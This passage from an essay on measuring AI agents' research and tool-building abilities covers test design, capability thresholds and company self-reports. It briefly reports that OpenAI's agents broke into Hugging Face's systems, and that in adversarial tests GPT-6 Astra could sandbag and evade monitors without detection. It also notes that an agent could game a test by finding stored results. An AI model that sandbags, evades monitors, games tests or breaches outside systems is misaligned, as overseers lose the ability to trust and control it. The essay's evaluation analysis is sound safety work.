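Opus 5.5's harness leads Claude Code because of a single bug fix. It succeeded in three of the six bug-fixing runs and Claude Code in two, while Claude Code did better on the graphics programs, with 0.507 against 0.447. With one fewer success, Opus 5.5's harness would have scored 0.402 overall and lost. Still, it is remarkable that an agent can come this close to a mature product in six hours. Kimi K3 came nearly as close, with 0.421, and its model calls cost $3.46, compared with $85.27 for Opus 5.5.

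All of these tests measure whether the agent can build a good system for others to use, but not whether using what it built would improve its own later work.

### What a sound test needs

To find out whether `read_log` and similar tools help an agent, a researcher could run it in three ways: without making tools, making them and discarding them, and making them and keeping them. The model, harness and general instructions should be the same each time. Two differences then separate the effects:

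value of making tools = score(make and discard) − score(no tools made)

value of keeping tools = score(make and keep) − score(make and discard)

In the runs without tool-making, the agent must still be able to write code for immediate use. Otherwise, the test measures the value of programming rather than the value of making tools.

An agent with several tools may benefit from only some of them. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) measures this by removing one tool at a time, and also runs the agent with none. Its results suggest that an agent uses its remaining tools more efficiently when a useless one is removed. Calling a tool may also cause difficulties even when the tool itself works. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separate the benefit of running a tool from the performance lost to the prompt format and the calling procedure. They found that when questions contained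 distracting material, models with tools did not always do better than models reasoning in text.

The tasks that measure the value of keeping a tool must be new. If the agent wrote `read_log` while looking at the 15 warm-up logs, the tool's success on those logs shows only that it fits them. The later tasks should include other logs from the same training program, and some from a new version of it, to see whether the tool still works or fails without warning. Log-reading tasks should also come up about as often as they would in real use, because a test made up entirely of logs would favour keeping the tool and one with a single log would favour throwing it away.

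The test also has to be large. The 960 pairs of runs on professional tasks in *Is Bash All You Need?* gave a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,600 pairs. The agent should build its collection of tools from scratch several times, because one tool that happens to be good or bad can affect hundreds of later tasks.

Finally, evaluators should count the resources spent on failed and unused tools, the tokens that tool descriptions take up in every prompt, and any human work, such as labelling test cases or reviewing repaired tools.

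## Where to set the threshold, and what it would show

Agents now run experiments competently when someone else sets the question, and they write working tools, though they seldom gain much from keeping them. These two abilities might still make a useful *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which people agree in advance to classify or handle a system differently. Interest in such a threshold comes mostly from AI research itself. In the workshop report *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies, and that some observers take this as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way.

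The argument for putting a threshold here has three premises:

1. An experiment gives a system information that its training data did not contain.
2. Writing tools widens what the system can do.
3. With both abilities, a system can improve its own work without a person in each cycle.

If all three are true, a system with both abilities can make further progress on a problem by itself, while a chat-style model can get only as far as its training and its user's last message allow.

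### What an experiment adds

The loss of 3.28 from the longer warm-up did not exist until the agent ran the experiment, so the model's training text could not have contained it. A web search also brings in text the model has not seen, but that text contains only what somebody already knew.

One objection is that a model can often guess what an experiment will find. If it gives one of two answers a probability p, its uncertainty in bits is

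U(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

On average, an experiment can remove at most the uncertainty the model starts with. That is 1 bit if the model gives two possible answers equal probability, but only 0.29 bits if it gives one of them a 95% probability.

Noise reduces the gain further. Suppose the longer warm-up either does nothing or lowers the loss by 0.03, with equal probability, and losses from identical settings again have a standard deviation of 0.02. Comparing one run of each setting then gives the agent about 0.18 bits of information on average, while five runs of each give about 0.6. The premise is true, but an agent can run many experiments and learn little from them. A test should use questions whose answers the model can't predict, and should score the conclusions instead of counting the experiments.

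### Whether tools add anything

Any agent with a command line writes scripts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in most of its desktop tasks, so the ability to write its own tools hardly distinguishes an agent from other current ones. In the create-and-discard comparisons, keeping the tools made no clear difference to success rates.

The premise is much stronger if it covers code in general. Agents in the simulated software company did much worse without a command line, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its own harness more than doubled its score. A threshold should therefore count a self-made tool only if the agent does worse on new tasks without it. That rule would exclude many of the tools described so far.

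### Closing the loop without a person

A chat-style model can already work in a loop if a person pastes commands and results back and forth. The model receives the same text as it would in an automated loop, but relaying it by hand takes far more human work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. A person who relays one command every 30 seconds can relay 960 in an eight-hour day, or about 20,000 in a month of 21 working days. Relaying a billion would take about 50,000 people. This is a rough figure, because not every decision is a command, but nobody would hire even 5,000 people for the job.

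A more serious objection is that engineering skill is not the same as judgement. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. It compares this to a career, in which a new employee might be asked to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The shadow evaluations found a similar gap between the agents' engineering and their choice of what to test.

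Models are getting better at smaller research decisions. gentic.news, which summarises Anthropic's data, reports that when people and models each chose the next step in research sessions, the best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is still much easier than choosing the project, because the session already has a goal.

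An agent can improve its work without choosing its goal, as autoresearch does when it lowers a loss overnight. The third premise is therefore true of work towards a goal that a person has set, but not yet of deciding which work is worth doing, so a threshold based on this argument should not be called something like "automated scientist".

### Degrees, harnesses and arbitrary lines

Any threshold of this kind faces two further objections. One is that ability comes in degrees, so every cut-off is arbitrary. On the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, for example, the author made predictions about "full automation of AI R&D", defined as the point where firing the leading AI company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, and admits that the 25% is "pretty arbitrary". For people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double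 or triple the median forecast.

This is a good reason to be modest about what a threshold means, though one is still worth setting. A pass mark of 80% is no better in itself than one of 75%, but people who fix either one beforehand can't move it after seeing the result.

The other objection is that results depend on the harness. GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench was more than ten times higher in one harness than in another, so a threshold between the two rates would have classified the same model both ways. Classifying the whole system, meaning a particular model in a particular harness with a stated budget, avoids this conflict. But anyone can put the model into a better harness a week later, and the old classification wouldn't cover the new system. A threshold on systems needs new tests whenever the harness changes substantially, and it has to allow for improvements that other people might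 make.

### The thresholds that developers use

OpenAI's best-known scale is a set of five levels that the company shared with its staff in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them, following a report by Bloomberg:

1. Chatbots, with conversational language
2. Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
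5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

At the time, OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at level 1 and close to level 2. A system that runs experiments and builds tools would fall between levels 3 and 4, but the descriptions are too short to place it exactly. A chat-style model that suggests a good idea to an engineer has aided in invention without taking any action.

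The order is also doubtful. The agents on alphaXiv worked together rather like an organisation, although few of their papers introduced anything genuinely new. Organising work and inventing things are arguably different abilities, and a system could acquire them in either order.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more exact, and it attaches consequences to its thresholds. For AI self-improvement, it has two:

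- *High*: the model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI then requires stronger security controls.
- *Critical*: the model can fully automate AI research. The sign of this is either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI then halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

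OpenAI calls the research-scientist agent a leading indicator and the faster progress, such as a new generation of models in four weeks, a lagging one. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that the pace was sustained, it would have about three new generations before it declared the threshold crossed. An ability test could give an earlier warning, which is the best reason for having one.

These definitions date from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting the framework after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

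Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI development compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Nearly all of these thresholds concern what happens to a company's research, not how an agent does on a set of tasks. This brings them closer to what people worry about, but makes them hard to measure, because the company has to estimate how fast it would have moved without the AI. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected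 to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also noted that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which Anthropic's argument did not account for.

The *Planned Obsolescence* post proposes milestones based on what would happen if people or machines were removed from the work. AI research reaches *adequacy* when AI systems could make some progress, however slow, with no people at all. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when progress would speed up without the people. Farming has not reached even adequacy. Modern machines multiply a farm's output, but the output would fall to zero if all the people left.

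The author thinks AI research has not reached adequacy either, because agents left alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but would not be totally shocked to learn that it already had. No company will remove its researchers to find out, but an evaluator can easily remove the person from a single task, and a good test of an agent does roughly this.

### What the companies report about themselves

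OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of how much of their research is now done by AI. Each company studied its own staff and used its own definitions.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

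The same post shows how much help the intern needs. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without an intervention, and failed tasks lower the share further. Researchers may have sometimes interrupted an agent that would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may differ from the rest.

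OpenAI also reports 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds a full workday to the count. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produce.

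Three days before the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported how the company's newest model did on tests for self-improvement. In the most realistic test, the model has to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs, which OpenAI places below its indicative threshold for High. This is consistent with the announcement, because the High threshold is set at the level of a mid-career engineer, a higher standard than an intern.

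Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

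To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. The company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees', so outsiders may soon be able to check the index (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

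Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of progress, and simple arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. If a share fᵢ of the work becomes sᵢ times faster, the whole becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Doubling the speed would also require the roughly 64% of tasks in which Claude only collaborates to go 60% faster. This calculation treats shares of tasks as shares of working time, which may not be accurate, and it ignores time spent waiting for computers. OpenAI likewise expects its overall progress to lag behind its figures for coding and experiments, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottlenecks.

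According to gentic.news, the median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview. By the same reasoning, even if the estimate is right, it doesn't mean that research progressed four times as fast.

### A threshold based on prediction

The newest proposal would put the threshold somewhere else. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose industry-wide capability thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human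 control*, the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Perplexity is another way of writing the loss from pre-training:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 3.31 gives a perplexity of 27.4, which means the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token is about the same as if 27 tokens were equally likely. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, covers all kinds of text, and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks.

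Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Comparison is hard partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same text the same overall probability, with a total loss of 3,000. If one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their perplexities are 20 and 11, although they predict the text equally well. Developers can correct for this by measuring the loss per character, but they would still have to agree on a text that no model has seen in training. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, which outsiders can't verify.

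The larger problem here is that perplexity measures only the model's weights. A chat-style model and an agent built on the same weights have the same perplexity, and so do the first and best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Regulators could use a perplexity threshold to identify models that deserve attention, but it can't show whether a system can run an experiment.

### One test with four conditions

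The methods in the earlier sections can be combined into a direct test. The evaluator gives the same model the same tasks under four conditions, with an equal budget in each:

| Condition | What the harness allows | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Text only | What the model can do from training and the task description |
| Single program | The model writes one program, sees its output once and answers | The value of running code |
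| Quick loop | Any number of actions, with results within seconds | The value of reacting to results |
| Slow loop | The same actions, but results arrive after hours | How much ability the agent loses when it has to wait |

The equal budget matters because a loop uses far more computation than one answer. Without it, some of the loop's advantage would come simply from the extra computation. In the single-answer condition, the model can use its budget to write many answers and choose among them.

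The evaluator can run all the training jobs for the two loops beforehand and store the results. The quick loop returns the stored result at once, and the slow loop returns it after as many hours as the job took. The agent gets the same information in both, so any difference in the scores comes from the waiting. This limits the agent to settings the evaluator has already tried, but a few hundred combinations would leave plenty of choice.

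The tasks must be new, and the model must not be able to guess the answers. A good way to limit guessing is to write the tasks in pairs with identical descriptions but opposite answers. For example, a longer warm-up might lower the loss in one version and raise it in the other, because of a difference in the training data that the model can discover only by running the training. A pair counts as solved only if the model gets both versions right. If a model that relies on the description chooses "lowers" with probability q, its chance of solving a pair is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

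The evaluator can also test tool-building by repeating both loops with software that discards every saved tool between tasks, as in the create-and-discard ablation.

The evaluator publishes the pass mark before the first run. It might require a success rate of at least 80% in the slow loop and a clearly higher score there than with a single program. Somebody also has to read the logs, because an agent that found the stored results would pass without doing any experiments.

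### How sure a result can be

Suppose an agent solves 17 of 20 pairs in the slow loop, or 85%. This is above the pass mark, but 20 is a small number. A standard 95% interval for a success rate, called the Wilson interval, is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96. For 17 out of 20, it runs from 64% to 95%. A system with a true success rate of only 70% would still solve 17 or more about one time in nine. If the evaluator wants the whole interval to lie above 80%, an agent that solves 85% needs about 250 pairs. The same formula gives 63% to 88% for Astra's 32 bugs out of 41.

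Running each of 20 pairs five times gives less information than running 100 different pairs once, because an agent that solves a task once will usually solve it again. If the correlation between runs on the same pair is 0.7, the 100 runs give about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 26, independent runs.

Showing that the loop helps takes far fewer tasks. Suppose the agent solves 17 of 20 pairs in the slow loop and 9 with a single program. It solves eight pairs both ways, nine only in the loop, one only with the single program, and two not at all. If the loop made no difference, the ten pairs with different outcomes would be like ten coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. An evaluator could then be fairly confident that the loop helps, but still not know whether the agent's success rate in the loop is closer to 65% or 95%.

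An agent that passed would have shown that, given a clear question, it can work for hours without a person and find out things it couldn't have known beforehand. The best current agents might well pass, at least in the quick loop. The threshold would separate them quite cleanly from chat-style models, but it is far below full automation of AI research, and passing it would be little evidence of how much faster a company's research is going.

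### When an agent fails

A failed test is harder to interpret, because the result depends on *elicitation*, the effort to get a model's best performance. A poor harness, a vague prompt or a small budget can hide an ability the model has. This happened to GPT-4o in the MLE-bench harnesses that let it stop early, and to Kimi K3 in the short robotics sessions. OpenAI's current version of PostTrainBench gives agents five hours instead of ten, which may also underrate a model that is slow to start.

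The model can also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. In adversarial tests that pushed Astra to evade the monitors, OpenAI found that it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags in ordinary tests, but it means that clean-looking logs aren't enough to rule it out. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI responds to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

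How much a failure shows depends on the quality of the elicitation. Suppose an evaluator thinks before the test that there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and that a model without it never passes. If the elicitation succeeds with 70% of capable models, then after a failure the chance that this model is capable is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 23%

With elicitation that succeeds 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Nobody knows the true figure for a real test, but an evaluator can get some idea of it by trying several harnesses and raising the budget until the score stops improving. The evaluator can also give the model to a second team that has not seen the first team's methods. If that team gets a much higher score, the first failure was mostly due to the harness.

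Developers who test their own models also face the consequences of a pass, such as more expensive security or a halt in development. They can get a low score without being dishonest if they stop improving the harness a little early. The published plan should therefore state the minimum effort to spend on the harness, along with the pass mark.
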